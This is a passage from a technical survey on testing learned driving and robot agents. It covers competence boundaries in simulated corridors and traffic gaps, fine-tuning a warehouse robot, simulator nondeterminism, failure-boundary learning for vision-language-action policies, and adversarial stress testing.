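The overall figure averages the three driving families that include scenarios where the agent should stop. One is the corridor. In the other two, the car turns left across a line of oncoming cars, with one family varying the speed of those cars and the other varying the distance between them.

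The label for the left turns comes from the recorded traffic after the run, because geometry doesn't determine whether a gap in traffic is large enough. The available time is the typical interval between two cars minus the time that one car occupies the crossing. In the tests that vary speed, the tested car needs 2.02 s to cross from a standstill and 1.00 s if it is already rolling. With a margin of 0.5 s, the car should go if it has at least 2.52 s and wait if it has less than 1.50 s. Between these values, the car has enough time only if it is already rolling, and these cases don't count towards decision accuracy.

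| Agent | Driving score | Decision accuracy (95% interval) | Stops at blocked widths, of 12 | Waits at short traffic gaps, of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 79.8 | 0.74 (0.67–0.81) | 12 | 13 |
| TFv6 | 75.5 | 0.60 (0.53–0.68) | 12 | 6 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 72.6 | 0.56 (0.50–0.61) | 3 | 0 |
| TF++ | 59.5 | 0.49 (0.41–0.57) | 12 | 0 |
| HiP-AD | 70.4 | 0.44 (0.39–0.49) | 11 | 0 |
| SimLingo | 63.0 | 0.28 (0.19–0.36) | 0 | 0 |
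| BridgeDrive | 71.8 | 0.26 (0.18–0.35) | 0 | 3 |

PlanT 2.0 appears here with the best of three versions. The other two reached 0.50 and 0.47.

The last two columns are the most useful. TF++ and HiP-AD stopped almost every time at a blocked corridor but never waited for a gap in traffic, so a good result with parked cars is weak evidence of how an agent handles moving ones. The expert was also unreliable in traffic and went at more than half of the gaps that were too short. But it crossed cleanly at every gap labelled as long enough, so the 2.52 s is achievable. HiP-AD had six such gaps in the tests that varied spacing and didn't cross cleanly at any of them.

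The averages need more caution because they depend on how the situations are weighted. Left turns make up two of the three families, so waiting for traffic counts twice as much as stopping at a blockage. The averages also weight going and stopping equally, so a car that never moves scores 0.5, higher than four of the six learned agents, even though nobody would prefer that car when roads are usually open. An operating model like the one in Bayesian safety validation could weight each situation by how often it occurs.

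The labels depend on the 2.30 m width and the 0.5 s margin. PlanT 2.0 drove through the 2.07 m corridor without contact in all three runs, although the corridor was labeled blocked. The researchers excluded such runs from decision accuracy. They also recalculated the results with that width counted as passable, and separately with margins from 0 to 1 s. The expert and TFv6 still ranked highest, and SimLingo and BridgeDrive still ranked lowest, but the order of the agents in between changed.

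### The same gap between other obstacles

Every scenario in the remaining four driving families is passable. One of these families also narrows a corridor, this time between a vending machine and two street barriers. All six learned agents attempted every width, from 3.06 m down to 2.32 m. The table compares the widths from which five of them pass cleanly.

| Agent | Between parked cars | Between vending machine and barriers |
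|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 2.51 m | 2.85 m |
| TF++ | 2.79 m | 2.69 m |
| TFv6 | 2.84 m | 2.69 m |
| BridgeDrive | 2.90 m | 2.77 m |
| SimLingo | 3.38 m | 2.44 m |

HiP-AD drops from first to last between the two tests, trading places with SimLingo. SimLingo's boundary differs by almost a metre, although both tests measure the same factor. This dependence on the rest of the scenario is the main weakness of varying one factor at a time. Applying a statement such as "SimLingo needs 2.44 m" to parked cars would be dangerous.

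Even a small change in the object can matter. In another family, fourteen objects stick out 0.5 m into the lane and leave about 8 m free. TFv6 passed twelve in every run, but stopped for the vending machine and for a plastic chair in two of three runs each. Bulat and colleagues want more runs before attributing this to the object. But if the object made no difference, four stops in 42 runs would involve only two objects about 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

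TFv6 also reacted strangely to a vending machine with two waste bins beside it. It stopped in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing reached into the lane. It passed every run only where the objects reached furthest into the lane. A logistic curve can only rise or only fall, so it can't describe this behavior. A tester should look at the individual runs as well as the fitted boundary.

When a vending machine was the only object that stuck out, by 0.49 m to 0.68 m, the expert, TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo each hit it in all 36 runs. TFv6 and BridgeDrive learned from the expert's demonstrations, which may partly explain their collisions. HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20 runs, so the task was possible.

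This result matters for how testers decide whether a scenario is fair. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) uses an expert of this kind to confirm that its scenarios can be solved. With the vending machine, that check would have rejected a whole family of passable scenarios. Measuring the free width avoids this problem, but it works only where geometry determines whether a scenario is passable.

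*Fail2Drive* provides many of the scenarios and agents that Bulat and colleagues use. It pairs 100 ordinary routes with 100 altered ones at the same places, and reports how much worse each agent does on the altered route. In one type of scenario, a wall blocks the whole road, usually with a picture of a road on it. All four agents that Gerstenecker and colleagues examined closely, including TF++, dropped from nearly perfect scores to zero. TF++ failed even though its laser scanner should detect the wall, and even though TF++ stopped in every run at the blocked corridor between parked cars. Its boundary for parked cars evidently doesn't extend to obstacles in general.

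### Fine-tuning the warehouse robot

Bulat and colleagues used the same two curves for a wheeled robot in the Isaac Sim simulator. The robot is at most 49 cm wide, and a neural network called X-Mobility steers it. It has to get past a single gap in a warehouse aisle, and the gap narrows from 2.5 m to nothing. Two heavy slabs form the gap in the first family, carts and pallets in the second, and stacks of cartons in the third. The robot could always detour through the neighboring aisle, but it never did.

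The researchers then trained two new versions on demonstrations from the first two families. They adjusted only the network's output layers (the policy heads) in one version and the whole network in the other. This training did not include the cartons. The table gives each version's competence boundary, the smallest gap from which it passes cleanly.

| | Released version | Heads retrained | Whole network retrained |
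|---|---|---|---|
| Slabs | 0.90 m | 1.10 m | all passable gaps |
| Carts and pallets | 2.25 m | 1.25 m | all passable gaps |
| Cartons | 1.50 m | 1.05 m | all passable gaps |
| Stops at blocked gaps | 15 of 55 | 0 of 55 | 0 of 55 |
| Decision accuracy | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

Retraining the whole network got the robot through every passable gap, and the improvement carried over to the cartons. But the retrained robot also drove into every blocked gap. This failure doesn't show up in the number of gaps passed or in decision accuracy, which rose from 0.34 to 0.50, so passable and blocked gaps need to be scored separately.

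It is less clear whether the released version could recognise a blocked gap at all. A "stop" means the robot neither passed nor touched anything before time ran out. All 15 of its stops were in front of cartons, where it also held back at most passable gaps and got through in only 11 of 35 runs. With slabs, carts and pallets it never stopped at a blocked gap. The training may therefore have removed a general reluctance to approach cartons rather than an ability to judge width. Either way, the retrained robot hits the stacks in a warehouse. But a developer who wants the stops back can't just restore the old behavior, and would probably have to train the robot on examples of blocked gaps.

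One robot and two rounds of training are too few to tell how often this happens. But the example shows why a developer should repeat the blocked scenarios after each round, even if the robot never had trouble with them before.

### When the same scenario ends differently

The warehouse simulator repeats a run exactly, so differences between runs come from random choices in the network. CARLA doesn't repeat runs exactly. Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched until a collision and then diverged. Because the same seed can lead to different verdicts, the researchers treat every run as a separate random draw.

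Other studies found the same problem on a larger scale. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured how far cars and pedestrians in CARLA strayed from their average path when a run was repeated. The deviation reached 59 cm and stayed below 1 cm only if the computer was at most 75% busy and the run ended at the first collision.

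In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each with TF++. The number of violations changed between runs in 96 of them (44%). This number can change without changing the verdict, since a run with one collision and a run with two both count as failures. Most runs began to diverge within the first few sensor readings, long before any collision, so ending a run at the first contact would not make it repeatable. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a simpler controller, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave varying results.

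In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) found that 1% to 74% of tests switched between pass and fail when rerun, depending on the simulator, the controller and the rule for deciding whether a test passed. Tests limited to lane keeping changed least. When they repeated every random test and kept the worst result, they found 12 to 888 more failures than with single runs.

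This is a good argument for placing the boundary at a probability. If a single failure in ten runs counts as a fail, a scenario needs a pass rate of about 93% to have an even chance of passing. In the braking example, this rule would move the boundary from 7.3 m to about 7.5 m, and more runs would move it further. The point where the pass rate is one half doesn't depend on the number of runs.

Some of the variation comes from the driving software rather than the simulator. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, repeated one scenario 20 times with the Apollo autopilot, which avoided a collision in 16 runs and crashed in the other four. They trace the difference to when messages from other parts of the software reach the planning module, which always produces the same plan when given exactly the same messages. Timing would also vary in a real car running this software, so this part of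 the band may well exist on the road, unlike variation from the simulator's own collision physics.

The effect of small differences also depends on the controller. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares two expert drivers over three runs of the same hard-braking scenario. The rule-based driver, which was also the expert in the corridor, repeated its speed exactly, while the speed of the driver trained by reinforcement learning varied considerably. This fits the corridor results, where the expert's boundary was identical for all three seeds, while the interval for TFv6 ran from 2.59 m to 3.14 m. BridgeDrive's boundary is only 6 cm higher than TFv6's, so with intervals this wide, the data can't show that TFv6 passes narrower corridors.

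Osikowicz and colleagues recommend at least ten runs per scenario. Testing all seven driving agents with three runs per scenario took about 220 hours on one graphics processor, so ten would take about a month. A tester can save time by adding runs only at widths near the estimated boundary. Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers that predict from a single run whether a test's results will vary between runs, with F1 scores (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 82% to 96%. Shortening tests may also help, since *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* reports that cutting a failing test down to the part that triggers the failure often makes the failure more repeatable.

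Bulat and colleagues did not test a real car or robot. More runs in CARLA or Isaac Sim would locate the simulated boundary more precisely, but would not establish where the real one lies. A difference of a few centimetres between two agents in a simulated corridor could easily disappear on a real road, just as the difference within two of the underwater vehicle's boundary pairs disappeared in the water.

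## Robot manipulation policies: using the boundary for training and handover

GenBo's boundary states supplied training data for a car, and in 2026 researchers began to use boundaries in similar ways for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the block on the coaster", and returns the next few movements of the arm and gripper. It usually starts as a large pretrained model and then learns a robot's tasks by imitating demonstrations.

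### Too many ways to change a scene

Bulat and colleagues could describe the warehouse robot's boundary with one number, the width of a gap. A VLA's scenario also includes a written instruction, the view from each camera and the arm's starting pose. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes a standard set of simulated tasks in seven ways: object layout, camera position, starting pose, wording, light, background and image noise. These divide into 21 components and give 10,030 test tasks. Some components are numbers, such as camera distance, and others are choices from a list, such as 950 background textures. A tester can't bisect between a painted wall and a brick wall, because nothing lies halfway between them.

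The table shows success rates for two policies from that study and two newer ones, from *RoboSeed* (2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Policy | Unchanged tasks | Starting pose changed | Camera changed | Layout changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94% | 6% | 14% | 69% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 32% | 56% | 74% |
| ABot-M0 (*RoboSeed*) | 97% | 61% | 66% | 79% |
| ΔWAM | 98% | 96% | 61% | 58% |

The four policies score within about four percentage points of each other on the unchanged tasks, but they have different weaknesses. π0 fails almost every time it begins from a new starting pose. The same change hardly affects ΔWAM, which has the most trouble with changes to the layout. A tester therefore can't choose a few important parameters in advance and use them for every policy.

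Mapping each factor separately doesn't solve the problem, because the factors interact. If two changes had independent effects, the success rates would satisfy

success with both = success with A · success with B / success with neither

Using the table's values in the equation, OpenVLA-OFT would succeed about 19% of the time when both the camera and the starting pose change. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on this policy, with 2,000 runs per pair. Their measure of interaction, which is zero when the equation holds, was consistently negative, so combined changes hurt the policy more than the separate results predict.

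A wide boundary along one factor can also be misleading. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell relatively little when the researchers reworded the instruction, but this was largely because the model ignored the instruction. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero because it tended to carry out the original task.

A success rate also does not show at what point in a task the policy fails. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) compares successful runs with failed runs that have the same starting state and random seed but differ by one change. When that change was a small shift of the robot's base, 14% of the failed runs ended in the first stage of the task, compared with about a third for larger shifts.

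### The step at which a run becomes a failure

Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, look for the boundary inside each run. They call their approach failure-boundary learning and base it on

recoverability(*s*, *k*) = probability that the policy succeeds from state *s* within *k* more steps

A run crosses the failure boundary at the first step where recoverability drops below a threshold, such as 0.5. This boundary, like GenBo's, is specific to one policy.

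Measuring recoverability means resetting the simulator to the same state 16 to 32 times and letting the policy continue from there each time. This takes too long to do throughout training, so Chen and colleagues use the phases of the task as a substitute. Placing a block on a coaster has four phases: reach (weight 0.10), grasp (0.25), carry (0.20) and place (0.45). A phase ends when the simulator's exact positions and forces meet a written condition, e.g., when the gripper is within 1.5 cm of the block.

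Suppose the robot grasps the block and drops it halfway to the coaster. Its credit is 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.5 · 0.20 = 0.45. The phase in which the run ended gets a reward of 0, and each phase completed before it gets the run's credit as its reward. The training label is

label = 2 · reward − 1

The carry phase therefore gets −1, while reaching and grasping get −0.1. A successful run gets between 0.8 and 1, depending on its speed.

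Chen and colleagues want these labels to preserve the useful parts of failed runs, but they do so only for runs that almost succeed. The robot in the example reached and grasped correctly, but training still slightly discourages both. If it had failed to grasp the block, the correct reach would have received a label of −0.3 or less. The earlier phases get a positive label only if the block travels at least three quarters of the way to the coaster.

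The researchers checked the substitute by measuring recoverability directly in 192 failed runs. The labels identified the correct phase of failure in 78% of those runs, compared with 52% for always guessing the most common phase. The median distance from the true crossing was 19 steps, or 1.9 seconds. The phases are therefore a reasonable guide to which part of the task needs work, but they don't identify the exact moment of failure.

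### From labels to better movements

The two policies in this study, π0 and π0.5, produce each movement by starting with random numbers and refining them in five steps. During training runs, the method adds some extra randomness at each step, so the robot tries slightly different movements. It then changes the policy according to

shift in the policy's output ∝ label · (sampled value − value the policy expected)

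If the randomness moved the gripper 2 mm to the left, the update shifts the policy's output to the right when the label is −1 and to the left when it is 0.9. The real update applies to the intermediate numbers, not to the final position. Many deviations in a failed phase have nothing to do with the failure, but their effects should largely cancel out over thousands of steps.

A second training term keeps the policy close to 50 demonstrations on the real robot. Without it, the success rate fell by 10 to 13 percentage points.

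Chen and colleagues tested the policies on a real arm with three tasks: placing a block, sweeping a cube into a dustpan, and inserting a connector with about 3 mm of clearance. The unseen conditions had a different tablecloth and background, dimmer light from one side, and random object positions. Each percentage in the table comes from 90 runs with π0.5.

| Training | Familiar conditions | Unseen conditions |
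|---|---|---|
| 100 real demonstrations | 79% | 54% |
| 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations | 57% | 41% |
| The same, then PPO with pass/fail rewards | 81% | 68% |
| The same, then PPO with phase rewards | 83% | 70% |
| The same, then failure-boundary learning | 84% | 72% |

The improvement from 41% to 72% is much too large to be chance, but it is less clear how much of it depends on locating the boundary. In unseen conditions, PPO with ordinary pass/fail rewards succeeded in 61 of 90 runs, PPO with phase rewards in 63, and the full method in 65. The difference is clearer in simulation, where the full method reached 79%, compared with 68% when only the final outcome earned credit.

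The method can learn only from failures that the policy reaches on its own. On the connector task, training from a policy that had seen no demonstrations left the success rate near zero, because its runs contained almost no successes. Starting from real demonstrations alone gave a 47% success rate in unseen conditions, starting from simulated ones alone gave 60%, and starting from both gave 70%. The 50 real demonstrations had kept the robot close to the behavior they showed, so it rarely entered the states where other failures begin.

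The labels also depend on the simulator. When the researchers changed object sizes by 20% and friction by a factor of four, the labels still agreed with the originals in 83% of runs, but simulated success dropped from 79% to 72%. Someone has to write the phase conditions for each new task, which took about two hours.

### WorldGuide: failure in a model's predictions

*WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids hand-written phases by using a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after a movement. This model predicts internal features of the coming camera images instead of the images themselves. A model trained only on successful runs may predict that an object will rise with the gripper even when the gripper closes beside it.

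Training has three stages. In the first, the model learns from successful and failed runs, including failures of half-trained policies. The second stage matches successful segments with failed segments from the same task that look as similar as possible around the moment of failure. A video model marks these moments, and the researchers check a sample by hand. Training then pushes the predicted features of the two segments apart until their distance reaches a set minimum. These matches resemble boundary pairs, but the method uses the most similar failure available, however different the two segments look.

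In the third stage, the world model stays fixed and the policy trains with an additional reward:

reward = −(distance between the predicted result of its movement and a successful demonstration)

The reward thus measures distance from a known success. It reflects distance to failure only if the second stage has arranged the features so that movements leading to failure are far from successful ones. The robot doesn't need the world model after training, so the model adds no delay.

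To find out whether the features distinguish failure from success, Liu and colleagues fitted a probe, a simple linear classifier, to the model's predictions. They used 22 successful and 20 failed runs of a two-armed robot stacking three blocks. A failed run was one that reached the 40-second time limit. The probe never trained on the runs that it had to classify. Its AUC for short segments was 0.993, which means that a random failed segment had a 99.3% chance of receiving a higher failure score than a random successful one. Averaged over each run, the scores separated the two groups perfectly. (The text then counts 17 failed and 92 successful trajectories, perhaps because the researchers divided some runs into subtasks.)

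The control weakens this result, because a probe could also distinguish early from late segments within successful runs, with an AUC of 0.972. The features therefore contain a lot of information about progress, and a robot that runs out of time has usually made little progress. The failure probe also reached 0.997 on early segments. Failure may be visible from the start, but a difference in the starting layout would also produce a high score.

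When failed runs continue until a timeout, a probe can also score well by detecting that the robot is already stuck, without giving any warning beforehand. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) found that 64% to 66% of the frames in one policy's failed simulated runs came after the failure had begun. The share was 9% to 14% on a real robot, where an operator stopped failing attempts.

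A larger experiment, with 109 failures with marked times and 100 successes from several simulated tasks, provides better evidence. The second training stage raised the AUC from 0.75 to 0.85 close to the failure but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.60 early in the run. The progress control barely changed, from 0.87 to 0.86, so the gain doesn't come from better knowledge of progress. The model can recognize many failures shortly before they happen, but it can't reliably predict them from the beginning of a run.

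The effect on task success was moderate. The table gives results for 12 tasks with randomized scenes in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Policy without a world model | 80.2% |
| World model trained on successes | 81.9% |
| World model trained on successes and failures | 83.5% |
| The same, with matched pairs | 86.1% |

Each success must be paired with a similar failure. Pairing it with a random failure of the same task reduced the success rate to 77.1%, lower than without a world model. Random pairs differ in layout and progress as well as outcome, so the model can distinguish the success from the failure without learning what caused the failure.

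On a real robot, WorldGuide succeeded in 11 of 60 runs (18.3%), compared with 7 of 60 (11.7%) for both π0 and π0.5. This difference could easily be due to chance. All three policies often repeated a movement that had just failed.

### When an agent can hand over the arm

A language-model agent can also direct a robot. It looks at the images, finds the objects and moves the arm with a motion planner, then calls a learned policy for the parts that involve touching things. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, ask from where the policy can take over. For a command *u*, such as "Pick up the stapler with the left arm", they define the handover boundary (they write "handoff") as

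*B* = {observations *o* from which the policy completes *u* with probability at least 1 − *ε*}

Despite its name, this is a region. With *ε* = 0.1, it contains the observations from which the policy succeeds at least 90% of the time. In the braking example, the fitted pass rate reached 90% at 7.49 m, so the region would contain only gaps of at least that size.

No one can measure this probability for every possible image, so Fang and colleagues instead measure how far the gripper is from the nearest gripper position in the policy's training demonstrations, with both positions taken relative to the target object. They ran the policy on 147 subtasks, with five starting poses for each. From new poses in randomized scenes, it succeeded in 83.7% of trials. The success rate was at least 82% in every distance group up to 40 mm, but 59% beyond 60 mm.

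This estimate is much coarser than the definition. It pools all the subtasks, while the definition applies to one command at a time. Five trials are too few to estimate a single subtask's success rate precisely, since even five successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 55%. The 40 mm limit also wouldn't satisfy an *ε* of 0.1. The distance leaves out the gripper's orientation, which caused one of the system's failures. An alarm clock was out of reach from above, so the agent handed over with the gripper tilted, and the policy lifted the gripper away from the clock.

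### Training a wider handover region

Policies normally learn whole tasks from the beginning, so their training data includes few of the positions in which an agent might leave the arm halfway through. Fang and colleagues instead train π0.5 on short segments around each contact. For grasping, the demonstrations start 8 to 12 cm above the grasp point, with varied sideways offsets and rotations. The agent's prompt includes the same height range, with instructions to move the gripper there, call the policy for a few seconds, check the result and reposition the gripper if the attempt failed. The designers therefore choose roughly where the boundary should be, and then train the policy to work there.

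In randomized RoboTwin 2.0 scenes, the complete system succeeded in 98.4% of 500 runs. Harness VLA, an earlier system whose agent calls a policy trained on whole tasks, reached 72.0%. Replacing only its policy raised its success rate to 93.0%, while replacing only its handover instructions raised it to 86.0%. The instructions helped even though they describe a different policy's boundary, so part of the gain probably comes from approaching the object first and checking each attempt.

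Checking also lets the system succeed more often than its policy alone, because the agent can retry a failed grasp. If a grasp works 83.7% of the time and a second attempt is independent of the first, at least one of them works 97.3% of the time. But the agent receives a signal from the simulator when the whole task is complete, and a real robot would need an operator or a detector to provide that signal. A well-defined boundary helps only if the agent can bring the arm inside it, so the choice of agent also matters. With the same policy and instructions, the success rate on 30 of the tasks was 98.7% with Claude Opus 5.5 and between 68% and 85% with four other language models.

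A second round of training extends the region to earlier parts of the task. The system records its own successful runs, removes failed attempts and unnecessary movements, and retrains the policy on these edited runs and the original segments. The agent can then hand over to the policy from the initial pose and take back control if progress stops. This cut the cost of language-model calls by 41% and the time per run by 38%, without lowering the success rate. These results are only indirect evidence of a wider boundary, because the agent may fall back on short calls whenever the policy struggles.

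Fang and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, which put a pear and an orange into a bowl. They leave a quantitative test for later.

### Why a map expires after retraining

In all three approaches, retraining changes the policy whose boundary the researchers are using. Chen and colleagues found that after training, runs crossed the failure boundary 31 steps (about three seconds) later. Recoverability rose by 21 percentage points near the old boundary, but by only 4 points in states well past it. During training, the most common failures moved from grasping to the last phase of each task, so a tester using a map from the first day would be checking grasps that the robot has since mastered.

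For this reason, Chen and colleagues discard the recorded runs after each update and collect new ones. WorldGuide keeps its world model fixed while the policy changes. The physics the model has learned stays valid, since a gripper that closes beside a block will still miss it. But the failures it learned from came partly from earlier, weaker policies, and a better policy may fail in ways that are rare in the model's training data. For the handover system, Fang and colleagues rewrite the agent's instructions and let it practise each task again after retraining.

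Failure monitors, models that raise an alarm when a robot's run seems likely to fail, have the same weakness. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested one on recorded runs of four VLAs. Its AUC was only 0.62 on the task it was trained on, and fell to 0.536, close to chance, after a switch to another task or policy version. Updating the monitor's last layer after every run improved its predictions for all four VLAs.

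An outdated map can also prevent the policy from improving. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with reusable skills, describes this problem in agents that use past outcomes to learn which states they can start a skill from. After a failure, the agent starts the skill from that state less often, so the skill gets less practice there and the state stays marked as a failure. The region the agent considers safe can keep shrinking even though more practice would have made it larger.

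After retraining, a tester can check whether the old boundary has moved by resetting the simulator to saved boundary states and running the new policy from them. Making 16 to 32 attempts from the crossing in each of the 192 failed runs would take about 3,000 to 6,000 short simulations. This check could miss a failure that retraining introduced elsewhere, such as the warehouse robot's collisions with cartons at blocked gaps.

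## Adversarial search for single failures of learned agents

Mapping the boundary takes many runs, and the map can be out of date after the next round of training. A tester can instead search for a single failure, which usually takes far fewer runs because the search can stop as soon as one run fails.

### Lowering the margin until a run fails

Falsification treats this search as an optimization problem. It starts from a written requirement, scores each run with a margin, and changes the inputs to lower the margin until it is negative. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds:

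margin = 120 − highest speed in the first 20 seconds

The search chooses seven throttle values and three brake values, evenly spaced over 50 seconds, and the simulator interpolates between them. If the first three throttle values are at the maximum and the rest are zero, the throttle begins to close after about 17 seconds and the car just stays under the limit, with a margin of +0.42. With all seven at the maximum, the margin is −0.21, and the search can end because this one run proves that the car can break the requirement.

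Most falsification tools choose the next inputs with a numerical optimizer. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead use a language model, which receives the names of the inputs and outputs, the results of earlier runs, and the moment at which the margin was lowest. It needed fewer simulations on average than the existing tools for 14 of the 21 requirements in a standard set. For six requirements, it typically found a violation in the first simulation, before it had any results to learn from. Names such as "throttle" and "speed" may have suggested which inputs to try. The names would probably help less with a failure caused by a quirk of a neural network.

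A search that only lowers the margin can get stuck at an input where every small change raises it. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, a tool for systems with neural network controllers. FalsifyAI reduces this risk by keeping a queue of inputs that produced new behavior and searching around each of them.

The attacker can also be a learned agent. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) trained a car to make the cars behind it crash into each other while staying safe itself. The cars behind it used conventional cruise control. In 1,000 samples on a multi-lane highway, the trained car caused about 155 crashes, compared with 118 for cross-entropy search, which repeatedly samples maneuvers and concentrates on the most successful ones. In a single lane, the trained car caused 104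 crashes, compared with 528 for cross-entropy search. But the 104 crashes scored slightly better than the 528 on both of the study's coverage measures, so the number of failures is a poor guide to their variety.

### The most likely failure

A search that can choose any disturbance will almost always find a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested car's lane at the last moment. Nobody could avoid that crash, and it tells the developer little. Their method therefore looks for the most likely failure instead of the one with the lowest margin. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

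maximize *P*(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *sₜ*, *aₜ*) subject to *sₜ* ∈ *E*

Here *P* is the probability of the whole run, with its states *s* and disturbances *a*, and *E* is the set of failure states.

Suppose an obstacle appears 8.5 m ahead of the braking car, which needs 7.3 m to stop. The network processes an image every 0.1 s and independently has a 10% chance of missing the obstacle in each one. The car moves 0.7 m closer to the obstacle with each miss. After two misses, 7.1 m are left and the car crashes with a margin of −0.2 m. After ten misses, the margin is −5.8 m. Falsification selects the ten-miss run because its margin is lower, even though ten misses have a probability of only one in ten billion. Adaptive stress testing selects the two-miss run because two misses are more likely, with a probability of one in a hundred.

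Reinforcement learning suits this problem because the probabilities along a run multiply, so their logarithms add up like rewards. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the learning algorithm chooses the disturbances, and its reward depends on how likely they are and whether the run ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than a tree search did, and more efficiently.

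In the braking example, the most likely failure is just beyond the boundary, because each additional miss makes the run less probable. The method can therefore return a point close to the boundary without searching for the boundary. However, it returns only one point, whose position depends on the assumed 10% chance of a miss. The most likely failure may also account for only a small part of the total risk. For example, fifty other kinds of failure, each with a probability of one in a thousand, would together be five times as likely as the two missed images.

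Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the near-collisions they found to its developers. They also introduced a variant that runs two systems side by side and looks for disturbances that make only one of them fail. After retraining a controller, a developer could use this variant to look for failures that the previous version didn't have.

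### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

If a run returns only pass or fail, the search has no measure of how close the run came to failing, and if failures are rare, nearly every run passes. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with agents that keep a simulated humanoid standing. A typical agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more episodes than the agent's entire training took.

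Earlier versions of the agent fall far more often than the final agent. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on the training records to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. To test the final agent, they drew a set of random starting conditions, ran the agent from the condition with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until it failed.

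They explain the idea with a simplified case:

probability of failure = difficulty of the start · weakness of the agent

If an early agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, the predictor learns much faster from the early agent's records which starts are difficult, because they contain more failures per episode. The predictor can misjudge the final agent's failure rate by any constant factor without affecting the search, because the error scales all predictions equally and leaves their order the same.

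For each task, the table shows the median, across five agents, of the expected number of episodes until the first failure. In the driving task, the agent had to drive along a randomly generated track without hitting a wall.

| Task | Random testing | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The median reduction was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The speedup was smaller, 27-fold for driving and 61-fold for the humanoid, because the predictor also has to be trained.

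The method depends on the final agent failing in ways similar to earlier agents. If training removes the old weaknesses and introduces a new one, the predictor has no examples of the new weakness.

### Indago

Indago, the tool in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, also learns from the training history but searches more actively. It trains a classifier to predict whether the agent will fail in an environment, using data from the agent's training but leaving out the earliest episodes, when the agent fails almost everywhere. In its most effective versions, the search starts from environments where the agent once failed. It repeatedly changes the parameter that most influences the classifier's prediction, and runs the agent only in the environment with the highest predicted chance of failure.

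For example, an agent may have failed to park a car in a certain spot early in training and then learned to do it. If Indago starts the car facing the opposite way, the agent may fail again.

Biagiola and Tonella tested agents that park a car, make a humanoid walk and drive along a track. They compared Indago with choosing environments at random and with Uesato and colleagues' method, which samples many environments and chooses the most promising. Each method generated 100 environments per task. In the two tasks where results vary between runs, they counted an environment as a failure only if the agent failed in more than half of ten runs.

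| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampling with a classifier | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Hill climbing improves one environment step by step, while the genetic algorithm evolves a population, as DeepJanus does. The genetic algorithm found the most failures, but they were less varied. When Biagiola and Tonella grouped similar parking environments, nearly all of the genetic algorithm's 27 failures fell into a single group, while the 13 from hill climbing were spread almost evenly over all the groups. In the driving task, the genetic algorithm's 42 tracks varied widely, but the car mostly failed on them in the same way. Biagiola and Tonella therefore recommend hill climbing unless only the number of failures matters.

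A simpler method, replaying environments from failed training episodes, produced 31 failures in parking, more than either version of Indago, but only 1 for the humanoid and 13 for driving. A tester should try this first because it needs no classifier, but it can only find failures in environments the agent has already encountered in training.

The classifiers were poor. On held-out training episodes, 24% to 62% of the failures they predicted were real, and they missed 52% to 88% of the actual failures. This is good enough for a search, which uses the predictions only to choose where to look and then runs the agent to check, but a map that relied on them would leave out most of the failures.

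If an agent rarely fails during training, a model that predicts the margin may work better than a classifier. For three agents trained in easier environments, a search guided by such a model found 3, 12 and 10 failures in the same three tasks, while a search guided by the classifier found 3 in each.

### Two irrelevant stones on a Go board

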